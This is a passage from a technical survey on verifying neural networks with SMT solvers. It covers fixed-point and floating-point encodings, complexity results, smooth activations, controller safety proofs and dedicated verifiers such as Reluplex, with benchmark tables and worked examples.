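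Even when the real-valued and quantised networks are both vulnerable, a counterexample for one may not work on the other. At 10 bits, a fifth of the real-valued counterexamples (only about four out of twenty) failed on the quantised network.

Giacobbe and colleagues show that neither robustness nor vulnerability at one precision necessarily carries over to higher precisions, because rounding errors do not shrink steadily. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three, so the rounded value falls and then rises. They construct a seven-neuron network that is robust around the input 3/2 with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable with two. In their MNIST experiment, some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

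Sena and colleagues checked a small network that classifies iris flowers at every width from 6 to 32 bits. One robustness property held at 8 bits, failed at 9, 10 and 11, and held from 12 bits on. Another failed at every width from 8 to 31 bits and held at 32. Sena and colleagues suggest that such properties are close to the limit of the network's robustness, where a tiny change can flip the answer.

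Every iris property held at 6 bits, but this is almost certainly not good news. The network needs all six bits for the integer part, which leaves none for fractions. Since the inputs lie between 0 and 1, truncation turns nearly all of them into 0. A network that receives the same input for every flower is perfectly robust but useless, because it cannot tell the flowers apart.

### Fixed-point arithmetic with bit-vectors

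In fixed-point arithmetic with F fractional bits, the device stores a real number r as an integer close to 2^F · r. With six fractional bits, it stores the weight 2 as 128. The product of two stored numbers has 2F fractional bits, so the device has to remove F of them. Giacobbe and colleagues encode each neuron in three steps, where w, x and b are the stored weights, inputs and bias:

1. **Multiply and add:** s = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.
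2. **Rescale and add the bias:** t = b + (s shifted right by F bits).
3. **Apply the activation function:** h = 0 if t < 0, h = M if t ≥ M, and h = t otherwise.

The upper limit M is there because quantised networks usually cap their ReLUs. Sena and colleagues' example has no cap, and its query looks like this in SMT-LIB:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(define-sort Fix () (_ BitVec 21))
(define-fun relu ((t Fix)) Fix
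  (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 21)) (_ bv0 21) t))

(declare-const a  Fix)
(declare-const b  Fix)
(declare-const h1 Fix)
(declare-const h2 Fix)

; the inputs 47/64 and 31/64
(assert (= a (_ bv47 21)))
(assert (= b (_ bv31 21)))

; the weights 2, 3, 1 and 4, each times 64
(assert (= h1 (relu (bvashr
  (bvsub (bvmul (_ bv128 21) a) (bvmul (_ bv192 21) b))
  (_ bv6 21)))))
(assert (= h2 (relu (bvashr
  (bvadd (bvmul (_ bv64 21) a) (bvmul (_ bv256 21) b))
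  (_ bv6 21)))))

; negated property: the output is below 2.7, so at most 172/64
(assert (bvsle (bvadd h1 h2) (_ bv172 21)))
(check-sat)
```

The answer is sat, but it becomes unsat if the inputs are 48 and 32. Replacing the two input equations with lower and upper bounds gives a query about a whole region of inputs.

**Rounding.** The operator `bvashr` shifts a signed number to the right, which rounds down. Shifting −3 by one bit gives −2, whereas truncation towards zero gives −1. Giacobbe and colleagues define the network with truncation towards zero but encode it with this shift, so the encoding can differ from the definition when a weighted sum is negative. Adding half a unit (here 32) before the shift rounds to the nearest value instead.

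The result also depends on when the device rounds. Giacobbe and colleagues round once per neuron, after the sum. Sena and colleagues model fixed-point code that rounds each product to the target precision before adding it. In their model, two products of half a unit each become zero if the device rounds down, although their sum is a full unit.

A 10-bit number with six fractional bits can range from −8 to just under 8, and a larger result overflows, wrapping around to a negative number. Bit-vector addition wraps the same way, so the formula reproduces this error when the device's arithmetic also wraps. Most devices use a wider register for the sum. For n products of B-bit numbers, Giacobbe and colleagues allocate 2B + log₂ n bits, which gives the 21 bits in the query above. Sena and colleagues instead calculate the largest value any neuron can take and choose enough integer bits to hold it.

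### From bit-vectors to Boolean logic

Z3, Yices and Boolector normally solve bit-vector formulas by bit-blasting, which replaces each bit-vector with one Boolean variable per bit and each operation with the circuit a chip would use to compute it.

Addition works as on paper, from right to left with carries. For the bits p and q and the incoming carry c, the sum bit is p ⊕ q ⊕ c, where ⊕ means "exclusive or", and the outgoing carry is true if at least two of p, q and c are true. Fourteen clauses describe this one-bit adder. A 21-bit addition chains 21 of these adders.

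Multiplication by a constant weight becomes a sum of shifted copies, such as 6x = 4x + 2x. A shift by a fixed distance needs no logic because the solver only relabels the bits. A comparison is a subtraction and a sign check, and a ReLU with input t selects either 0 or the corresponding bit of t at each bit position.

The Boolean engine can decide the resulting clauses without a theory solver, which avoids the long fractions that slow down simplex. But the linear structure is lost, so the Boolean search has to cover every carry in every sum as well as the ReLUs. A network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons has about 52,500 weights. If each requires one addition about 20 bits wide, the circuit contains roughly a million one-bit adders before any simplification.

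The order of the additions greatly affects solving time. Adding 784 products one after another creates a chain of 783 additions. A balanced order, which repeatedly splits the sum in half, needs the same number of additions, but its longest chain has only ten. With the long chain, Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and reached Giacobbe and colleagues' 16-hour limit on every query at 7 bits or more. The times in the table above are for the balanced order.

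On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, their method proved 99 percent of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits, every query timed out.

The same encoding can check properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and put two copies of it into one formula, with inputs describing students who differed only in gender. They raised the permitted difference between the two predicted scores until the solver returned unsat. Gender alone could change the predicted score by up to 15 points at 10 bits and 21 points at 6 bits. The average test error barely changed between the two, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the increase.

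### PSPACE-hardness

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long the computation takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every u there is an e that differs from u". A solution to this formula is a table that sets e = 1 when u = 0 and e = 0 when u = 1. With k "for every" variables, a table can have 2ᵏ entries.

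Henzinger and colleagues store such a table in a single neuron with a 2ᵏ-bit value. In the example, u becomes the constant 01, which lists its two possible values, and e becomes a two-bit input. The output condition requires the bitwise exclusive or of u and e to be 11, which only e = 10 satisfies. In general, the network supplies the constants and ensures that each table depends only on the variables before it. The output condition then tests all 2ᵏ cases at once. The translation remains short because each width is written as a number, and even 1,048,576 has only seven digits.

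The hardness therefore comes from neurons whose bit-width is exponential in the length of their description. In practice, quantised networks use perhaps 4 to 8 bits, and at such widths the problem is in NP, for the same reason as over the reals. Henzinger and colleagues present the theorem as a partial explanation of why verifiers handle much smaller quantised networks than real-valued ones, but it is a weak explanation for 8-bit networks. They note that the proof uses output conditions more general than the usual linear inequalities, and that the exact complexity is open, with nondeterministic exponential time as the upper bound.

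They describe another difference that may be a better explanation. A ReLU over the reals consists of two straight lines, which suit linear programming. Rounding turns it into a staircase, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

### Smaller formulas

Henzinger and colleagues also made the formulas easier to solve. Before calling Boolector, their program calculates an interval for every neuron, as abstraction-based verifiers do. It uses the intervals to remove cases of the activation function that cannot occur and to give each variable only as many bits as its interval requires. It also reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, for example, 6x can be written as 3x shifted left by one bit.

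They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, using Giacobbe and colleagues' balanced encoding as the baseline. Boolector passes its clauses to a separate Boolean solver, and they ran the baseline with two, Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL. The table shows the number of robustness queries solved.

| Largest pixel change | Queries | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | New encoding with CaDiCaL |
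|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time per solved query was 8,803 seconds for the baseline with Lingeling, 2,798 seconds for the baseline with CaDiCaL, and 5 seconds for the new encoding. The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude therefore includes a factor of about three from switching to CaDiCaL, the newer Boolean solver. The comparison probably still understates the improvement, because the medians cover only solved queries and the new encoding solved many that the baseline could not. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the new encoding solved 194 of 264 queries and the baseline with CaDiCaL solved 52.

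Nearly all of the gain came from removing impossible cases of the activation function. Without this step, the number of solved MNIST queries dropped from 318 to 88, fewer than the 115 that the baseline solved with the same Boolean solver. Without the narrower variables, the number dropped only to 315, and without the reused multiplications, it dropped only to 316. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two steps create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting.

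### Z3 and Yices on quantised networks

Z3 does poorly in both main comparisons of solvers on quantised networks, but their results for Yices differ. Giacobbe and colleagues added a solver comparison to the February 2020 version of their paper. Henzinger and colleagues report that Z3, Yices and CVC4 all performed much worse than Boolector in that comparison, so they used only Boolector in their own experiments.

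Sena and colleagues found Yices the fastest. They write the network as a C program and give it to ESBMC, which checks C code by translating it into SMT formulas and can call Bitwuzla, Boolector, Yices or Z3 to solve them. The test set contained 81 queries about the iris network, which has 7 hidden neurons, and 75 about a network that recognises vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels and has 14 hidden neurons. They used word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits.

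Bitwuzla and Boolector took almost the same time. Yices was considerably faster than Boolector on most queries, and a hundred times as fast on some. Z3 failed to complete most of its runs and was generally orders of magnitude slower than the other three. Sena and colleagues show the times only in scatter plots that omit Z3, so an exact ratio between Yices and Z3 isn't available. They set no time limit, and the runs that failed had exhausted the machine's 128 GB of memory. The *QNNVerifier* results mentioned earlier come from the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

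Sena and colleagues speculate that Yices won because ESBMC's formulas combine bit-vectors with arrays and uninterpreted functions, and Yices was then the leading solver for that combination in SMT-COMP. That could also explain the disagreement with Giacobbe and colleagues, whose formulas contain only bit-vectors. Network size is another possible reason, since the MNIST network has 784 inputs, whereas the vowel network has 25 and the iris network has 4.

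Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of solver. When ESBMC did not simplify expressions, every query ran out of memory. Adding intervals for each neuron, calculated by a separate program, Frama-C, made some proofs up to a hundred times faster but did not speed up the search for counterexamples. Both networks use smooth activation functions, which Sena and colleagues replaced with look-up tables. All 156 queries finished when inputs to the table were rounded to two decimal places. With three, all 62 queries that have a counterexample ran out of memory, while 90 of the other 94 finished.

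Sena and colleagues also tested a much larger network family, ACAS Xu. ESBMC with Yices proved one property on all 45 networks, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, timed out on 13. But ESBMC checked quantised versions of the networks. To avoid overflow, the researchers used 28 of the 32 bits for the integer part, which left four for the fraction and made every value a multiple of 1/16. Truncation then turned any weight between −1/16 and 1/16 into zero. If many of the weights are that small, the quantised networks would be far simpler than the originals, which might explain why ESBMC took nearly the same time on all of them.

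### Floating-point code

Most unquantised networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Their rounding errors are much smaller than those of quantised networks, but they can still break a property. For example, the activation function softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for the floating-point number three steps higher.

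Such differences seldom change the answer to an ordinary query. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the neural network verification competition into C and re-ran the known counterexamples, which still worked for 206 of 208 properties. But an attacker can look for the exceptions. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who constructed counterexamples for the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the real-valued version robust.

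Z3 accepts floating-point formulas directly, but Yices does not. In SMT-LIB, `(fp.add RNE x y)` adds two floating-point numbers and rounds the sum to the nearest one. Yices users must first translate each operation into bit-vectors. The circuits for these operations are large. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers means multiplying two 24-bit integers, adding the exponents, then shifting and rounding the result. Addition requires shifting one of the numbers by a distance that depends on both exponents.

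The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. ONNX files do not fix this order, so the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 uses C programs, which do. Its 912 programs range from single activation functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues, who built the benchmark, established in advance whether each program's property holds, for example by trying all possible 32-bit inputs of a function. It holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

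They ran eight verifiers for C code, with limits of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11 percent of the verdicts were correct, 3 percent were wrong and 86 percent were missing. These results are for whole verifiers, which differ in much more than their solvers, so they do not show how Z3 compares with Yices on floating-point formulas.

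Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, which a user can often detect by running the program on the reported input. In the other ten, PeSCo reported a false property as proved, which is more dangerous.

Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from a standard library. A verifier that lacks the library's code may have to allow results that the real function never returns. When Manino and colleagues added an implementation of these functions to the 180 affected programs, nearly all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on them disappeared, with almost no loss of correct ones. ESBMC solved fewer of these programs, probably because it had more code to analyse.

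The verifiers did best on single layers, where they solved 42 percent of the programs on average. Of the 331 programs with networks from the verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven verifiers solved none. ESBMC, the most successful verifier without wrong verdicts, could prove properties only of tiny networks. In one category that varies layer width, all its proofs were for networks with fewer than 80 parameters.

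Newer versions of ESBMC have not consistently done better. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts, up from 162 in 2024, but also ten wrong ones. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but only 114 correct ones.

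## Smooth activations and non-linear arithmetic

Unlike the ReLU, smooth activation functions do not consist of linear pieces. Two common ones are the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh):

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

Sigmoid and tanh both contain the exponential function, which polynomials cannot describe exactly. For any nonzero rational number q, e^q is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so no formula in non-linear real arithmetic (QF_NRA) can define it.

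### Support in Z3 and Yices

Guidotti and colleagues wrote the sigmoid in their queries as `(/ 1 (+ (exp (- x)) 1))`. MathSAT and cvc5 accept the function `exp`, but in 2023 neither Z3 nor Yices did.

This has probably not changed. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* list no exponential function among the additions from version 4.8.9 to 4.15.4, and the first addition listed for version 5.0 is a theory of finite sets. Yices handles polynomials, but exponentials would require quite different methods.

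Z3 has a power operator, `^`. According to an answer to Nguyen in *z3 support for nonlinear arithmetic*, it works only when Z3 can simplify the exponent to a number. For example, if y = 3, Z3 can simplify xʸ = 2 to x³ = 2. In *z3 support for exponentials*, the asker defined exp(x) as 2.718281828459045ˣ, and Z3 could check that exp(0) = 1. In a verification query, the exponent depends on the network's input, so Z3 cannot simplify it to a number.

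Another workaround is to declare `exp` as a function without a fixed meaning and add some of its laws as axioms. Zucker, who builds a proof assistant on Z3, starts with exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y). Since this law holds for the real exponential, an unsat answer remains valid. But the constant function 1 also satisfies the law, and it would make every sigmoid neuron output 1/2. A sat answer could therefore describe a network that does not exist, unless further axioms rule out such functions.

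### Sixty queries with sigmoid and tanh

Guidotti and colleagues' electric-motor study included 30 queries on sigmoid networks and 30 on tanh networks, with the same layer sizes, input regions and tolerances as the ReLU queries. MathSAT solved 7 of the 60 within an hour, and cvc5 solved none.

All seven were sigmoid queries with the larger tolerance, δ = 1, and all were unsat. These are MathSAT's times for that tolerance:

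| Neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 s | 1.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 16 + 8 | 209 s | 54 s | 796 s |
| 32 | 1,475 s | unsolved | unsolved |
| 32 + 16 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |
| 64 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |

At ε = 0.001, doubling a single layer from 16 to 32 neurons made the proof more than 600 times slower. MathSAT needed 0.05 seconds for the corresponding ReLU network with 32 neurons. On the two smallest architectures, MathSAT consistently solved only the sigmoid queries with δ = 1, although Guidotti and colleagues write that it consistently solved the queries on both.

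The encoding may have made the tanh queries harder than necessary. It uses both eˣ and e⁻ˣ, so the solver has to derive the relationship between them. The equivalent form 2/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1 contains only one exponential.

The lack of sat answers is probably due to σ(z) being irrational for every nonzero rational number z. A solver that calculates with rational numbers therefore usually cannot write down an exact counterexample and has to show indirectly that one exists. If the reference values in these queries were wrong, as they appear to have been in the ReLU queries, running the network once might have settled many of the queries that MathSAT could not.

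### Replacing the curve with linear pieces

Z3 and Yices can handle a sigmoid network if the user replaces each sigmoid with something simpler. One option is to enclose the curve in boxes. Since the sigmoid always increases, its values for x between 0 and 0.5 lie between σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.6225, which gives the condition

0 ≤ x < 0.5 ⇒ 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.6225

The user has to round the limits of the boxes outwards, since the exact values are irrational. The boxes then contain every point of the curve, so an unsat answer proves the property for the real network. A sat answer may be spurious, because the boxes also contain points that are not on the curve. NeVer, the tool from 2010, switched to narrower boxes when a sat answer was spurious.

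In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), Grundt, Jurj and colleagues used boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, plus one unbounded box at each end. This gives each neuron 34 cases, compared with two for a ReLU. Ten neurons therefore have about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. The boxes near the centre are 0.12 high, so an output that adds 50 such neurons could be uncertain by about 6.

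Sloped lines bound the sigmoid much more tightly than boxes do. For negative x, the sigmoid curves upwards, so between any two of its points it lies below the line connecting them and above its tangents. For positive x, it curves downwards, so it lies above the connecting line and below its tangents. On a piece of width 0.5, the strip between the connecting line and the tangent at the midpoint is at most about 0.003 high, which is 40 times tighter than the tallest box with the same number of cases.

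A lookup table, as in the quantised networks, replaces the curve with a step function instead of enclosing it between bounds. If the device uses the same table, this replacement introduces no error. Otherwise, both sat and unsat answers can be wrong for the original network.

### Replacing the curve with polynomials

Polynomials can follow a curve with fewer cases. For example, e⁻ˣ is never less than 1 − x. Since y = σ(x) means that y(1 + e⁻ˣ) = 1, and y is positive, every point on the sigmoid satisfies

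y(2 − x) ≤ 1

As with boxes, an unsat answer based on such a bound is valid, but a sat answer may be spurious. A polynomial approximation without an error bound would make both answers unreliable.

MetiTarski, a theorem prover for inequalities with functions such as the exponential, also produces polynomial problems. The SMT-LIB library contains many of them, including *exp-problem-10-3-weak-chunk-0008* (2014). They served as benchmarks for the polynomial procedure now in Z3.

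### How Z3 and Yices decide polynomial constraints

*Solving Non-Linear Arithmetic* (Jovanović and de Moura, 2012) describes this procedure, called nlsat in Z3. Yices uses the same approach within a more general framework called MCSAT ("model-constructing satisfiability").

Whereas CDCL(T) leaves the numbers to a separate theory solver, nlsat chooses them as part of the search, one variable at a time:

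1. **Assign.** Pick a value for the next variable that satisfies every constraint containing only that variable and earlier ones.
2. **Explain.** If no value works, find the few constraints responsible. Calculate a region around the current values of the earlier variables in which the same conflict occurs.
3. **Exclude.** Add a clause that rules out the region, go back, and choose another value.

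Take the question of whether a sigmoid neuron with an input x ≤ 1 can output 0.9 or more. With the polynomial bound, the constraints are

y(2 − x) ≤ 1 ∧ y ≥ 0.9 ∧ x ≤ 1

Suppose the solver first chooses x = 0. The first constraint becomes 2y ≤ 1, so y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.9.

For any x below 2, the first constraint means y ≤ 1/(2 − x). This limit rises with x and reaches 0.9 at x = 8/9, so every x below 8/9 leads to the same conflict. The solver learns x ≥ 8/9, which excludes infinitely many values at once. It then tries x = 1, where y can lie between 0.9 and 1, and returns sat.

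This counterexample is spurious because σ(1) is only about 0.73. If the input region were x ≤ 0.5, the learned condition x ≥ 8/9 would contradict it, and the solver would correctly return unsat.

The condition x ≥ 8/9 does not appear in the original formula. Ordinary CDCL(T) builds its conflict clauses from existing inequalities, but nlsat must also generate new ones. It does this by projection, which derives polynomials in the earlier variables from those in the conflict. Here projection gives 9x − 8, which is zero exactly where the two limits on y meet. To guarantee that the search ends, Jovanović and de Moura require all new constraints to come from a finite set.

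Polynomial constraints can have irrational solutions. Nlsat stores an irrational value as a polynomial and an interval that contains only one of the polynomial's roots. For instance, √2 is the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2.

Projection comes from an older method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the whole space into cells where no polynomial changes sign. In the worst case, its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables n, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Nlsat usually does much less work because it projects only the polynomials involved in a conflict. But a network formula can have hundreds of variables, and a conflict near the output may involve many of them.

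### Solvers that accept the exponential

MathSAT uses incremental linearisation, which Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues developed for polynomials and for exponential and trigonometric functions. The solver first treats `exp` as an unknown function and solves the remaining linear problem. If the solution contains a wrong value, such as exp(1) = 1, the solver adds a linear constraint that excludes it. Here, the tangent at 0 gives exp(x) ≥ 1 + x, so exp(1) must be at least 2. Unsat answers are valid because the real exponential satisfies every added constraint.

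Moradkhani and Fränzle chose iSAT for networks with smooth activations, since most SMT solvers support only functions made of linear pieces. iSAT gives every variable an interval of possible values and narrows it by working through the equations in both directions. If y = σ(x) and x ≤ 1, then y is at most 0.7311. If the query also requires y ≥ 0.9, no value is left for y, so iSAT returns unsat, whereas the polynomial bound gave a spurious sat. When narrowing makes no more progress, iSAT splits an interval and searches each part.

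iSAT calculates with floating-point numbers but rounds every interval outwards, so no solution is lost. Its unsat answers are therefore proofs. It often cannot confirm a solution, though, and instead returns a "candidate solution", a small interval for each variable that may or may not contain one. dReal, another solver based on intervals, has a similar limitation. Its unsat answers are exact, but its positive answer, "δ-sat", means only that the formula has a solution if every constraint is relaxed by a small amount δ.

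Grundt and colleagues compared three encodings of the sigmoid in iSAT, using 16 networks that decide whether a train should brake. With four queries per network and a four-hour limit per query, iSAT finished 36 of 64 runs with a built-in sigmoid, 32 with the sigmoid composed from `exp`, and 26 with boxes. These totals include runs that ended in a candidate solution.

They conclude that the boxes are not worthwhile. But they tested only flat boxes, in a solver designed for non-linear arithmetic, so sloped lines might perform better in Z3 or Yices.

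In a harder test, each network had to advise braking whenever the train was too close to the one ahead. Of the 16 networks, iSAT proved this for 6 using the built-in sigmoid and for 2 using the composed one. The largest of the six had 200 neurons. On two digit classifiers with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, iSAT proved 119 of 360 robustness queries. Each query compared the correct digit with one other digit, so proving that an image's label is robust takes nine queries. These networks are far larger than those MathSAT handled, but the queries differ too much to rank the two solvers.

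### Networks that steer a physical system

Even if a network uses only ReLU activations, a query is non-linear when the property contains products or squares of variables. This is common for controllers. For example, a vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a cruise control that follows another car. The network receives the distance p and the relative speed v, which is negative when the cars are getting closer, and returns an acceleration. With maximum braking B, the car can still avoid a collision if

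p ≥ v² / (2B)

The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It may leave the speed unchanged only if the car will still have enough distance to stop at the next decision, so p + 0.1v must be greater than v²/(2B). With B = 100 and v = −20, the car needs a distance of 2 to stop, and the network may leave the speed unchanged only if the current distance is greater than 4.

Teuber and colleagues first prove, without considering the network, that any controller that obeys such rules is safe forever. They then use a solver to check whether the network can break a rule in a state from which a collision is still avoidable. If the answer is unsat, the car never collides, provided the model of the cars is correct.

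The N³V paper tests its tool and six other solvers on two versions of ACC_Large, a network with 256 ReLUs and two inputs. The original version is unsafe, and the retrained version is safe in the region checked. The time limit was 12 hours.

| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | unknown, 510 s | unknown, 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | unknown, 2,550 s | unknown, 2,269 s |
| cvc5 | timeout | timeout |
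| MathSAT | timeout | timeout |
| dReal | timeout | timeout |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| N³V | sat, 87 s | unsat, 124 s |

Z3++ and cvc5 took first and second place for non-linear real arithmetic in the 2023 solver competition. The comparison does not include Yices. Newer versions of Z3 may do better because, according to its *RELEASE NOTES*, version 4.13.1 added a new form of projection to nlsat and a new way to order variables.

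Teuber and colleagues also tried a method by Genin and colleagues that encloses the safety condition in boxes, which makes the whole query linear. Z3 still had not finished checking the original network after more than 50 hours, so the polynomials are not the only difficulty. Yet 100 random inputs would include at least one that leads to an unsafe action about 95 percent of the time, because about 3 percent of that network's inputs do.

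N³V itself uses Z3, but only for small parts of the problem:

1. It encloses the polynomial conditions in linear pieces and divides the query into linear ones.
2. nnenum, a dedicated verifier, searches these for regions that may contain a counterexample. Within each region, every ReLU keeps the same phase.
3. Z3 checks each region against the original polynomials. Since the network is linear there, its outputs can be written directly in terms of the inputs, and only the two inputs remain as free variables.

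This keeps the doubly exponential term small. For N ReLUs, I inputs and M conditions in the property, Teuber and colleagues estimate a worst case of 2 to the power M + N + 2ᴵ, compared with 2 to the power M + 2ᴺ⁺ᴵ if a procedure for polynomial arithmetic receives the whole network. For ACC_Large, the last term of the exponent is 2² instead of 2²⁵⁸. On the original network, Z3 rejected 1,889 regions as spurious in the 87-second run.

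The exact check also helped verify aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each. N³V analysed eight of them, one for each previous advisory, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. It proved two safe in about 20 minutes each and found counterexamples for the other six. One of the two proofs, for the previous advisory "do not climb", succeeded only because Z3 eliminated spurious counterexamples that the linear pieces had left.

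## General SMT solvers against dedicated network verifiers

In N³V, Z3 only checks small polynomial problems, and the dedicated verifier nnenum handles the network itself, where general solvers are weak. Z3 and Yices can derive almost nothing about a neuron until they split on its phase. Dedicated verifiers build the ReLU into the arithmetic, so they can often settle a query with few or no splits.

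### Reluplex repairs ReLUs before splitting them

Simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, treats ReLUs the same way. If a neuron's output h differs from max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum, Reluplex changes either h or z to repair the pair.

Suppose the query on the absolute-value network requires 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. The equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂, and every variable starts at 0.

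1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the output equation true, it also raises h₁ to 0.5.
2. Now h₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is 0, which breaks the first ReLU. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
3. The equation z₁ = x no longer holds, so x rises to 0.5.
4. The equation z₂ = −x no longer holds either, so z₂ drops to −0.5. The second ReLU still holds, because max(0, −0.5) is 0 and h₂ is already 0.

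The answer is sat with x = 0.5, and Reluplex reached it without guessing a phase.

Repairs do not always converge like this, because fixing one ReLU can break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits into cases only when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

During the search, Reluplex also calculates tighter bounds from the rows of the tableau. If the lower bound of z rises above 0, the neuron must be active, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on its ReLU. Simplex programs often use this step sparingly because it takes time, but Katz and colleagues found it extremely useful for networks because, after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the new bounds often fixed the phases of all the others.

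Reluplex uses double-precision floating-point arithmetic because Katz and colleagues estimate that calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. Its results therefore lack the full guarantee that exact arithmetic provides.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

In their main evaluation, Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Some properties apply to only a few networks, so there were 171 queries. Times and case splits in the table are totals over the networks in each row.

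| Property | Networks | Answer | Time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | unsat | 109.6 h | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2 | 1 | unsat | 8 min | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | sat | 22.9 h | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | unsat | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | unsat | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | unsat | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | unsat | 50.1 h | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8 | 1 | sat | 11.1 h | 116,697 |
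| 9 | 1 | unsat | 27.7 h | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | unsat | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of computing time. Properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, averaged 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 6 took more than two days on one network. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

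The number of splits is small compared with the number of possible cases. For property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits contained 47 ReLUs on average. A complete tree of that depth would have about 10¹⁴ branches, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network. (The 8 minutes for property 2 may be a misprint. They imply 190 splits per second, whereas every other row has between 2 and 5.)

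The 35 sat answers for property 2 showed that the property was too strict, and they did not lead to changes in the networks. The property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks sometimes violate it because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

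Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is still based on simplex but supports more activation functions. The fastest current verifiers do most of their computation without simplex.

### Bounding the output by substitution

Dedicated verifiers make heavy use of the three inequalities that users can also add to a formula for Z3 or Yices. For a weighted sum z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, they are:

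h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, they form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. No smaller convex shape contains the whole graph of the ReLU. On the absolute-value network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the triangles prove y ≤ 1 without any split.

A linear programming solver can find the best bound the triangles allow for the whole network, but this is slow for large networks. Bound propagation is faster. It replaces each ReLU with a single straight line above or below it, then substitutes backwards from the output to the input.

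The absolute-value network is too easy to show where this method needs help. If the second output weight changes from 1 to −1, the output becomes w = h₁ − h₂, which always equals x. Suppose the property is that w never exceeds x by more than 0.1. Bound propagation looks for an upper bound on w − x:

1. Since h₁ has a positive coefficient, it needs an upper bound, which the triangle gives as (x + 1)/2.
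2. Since h₂ has a negative coefficient, it needs a lower bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. Here z₂ = −x, so h₂ ≥ −αx.
3. Substituting both gives w − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x, which simplifies to 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.
4. For x between −1 and 1, this is at most 1/2 + |α − 1/2|.

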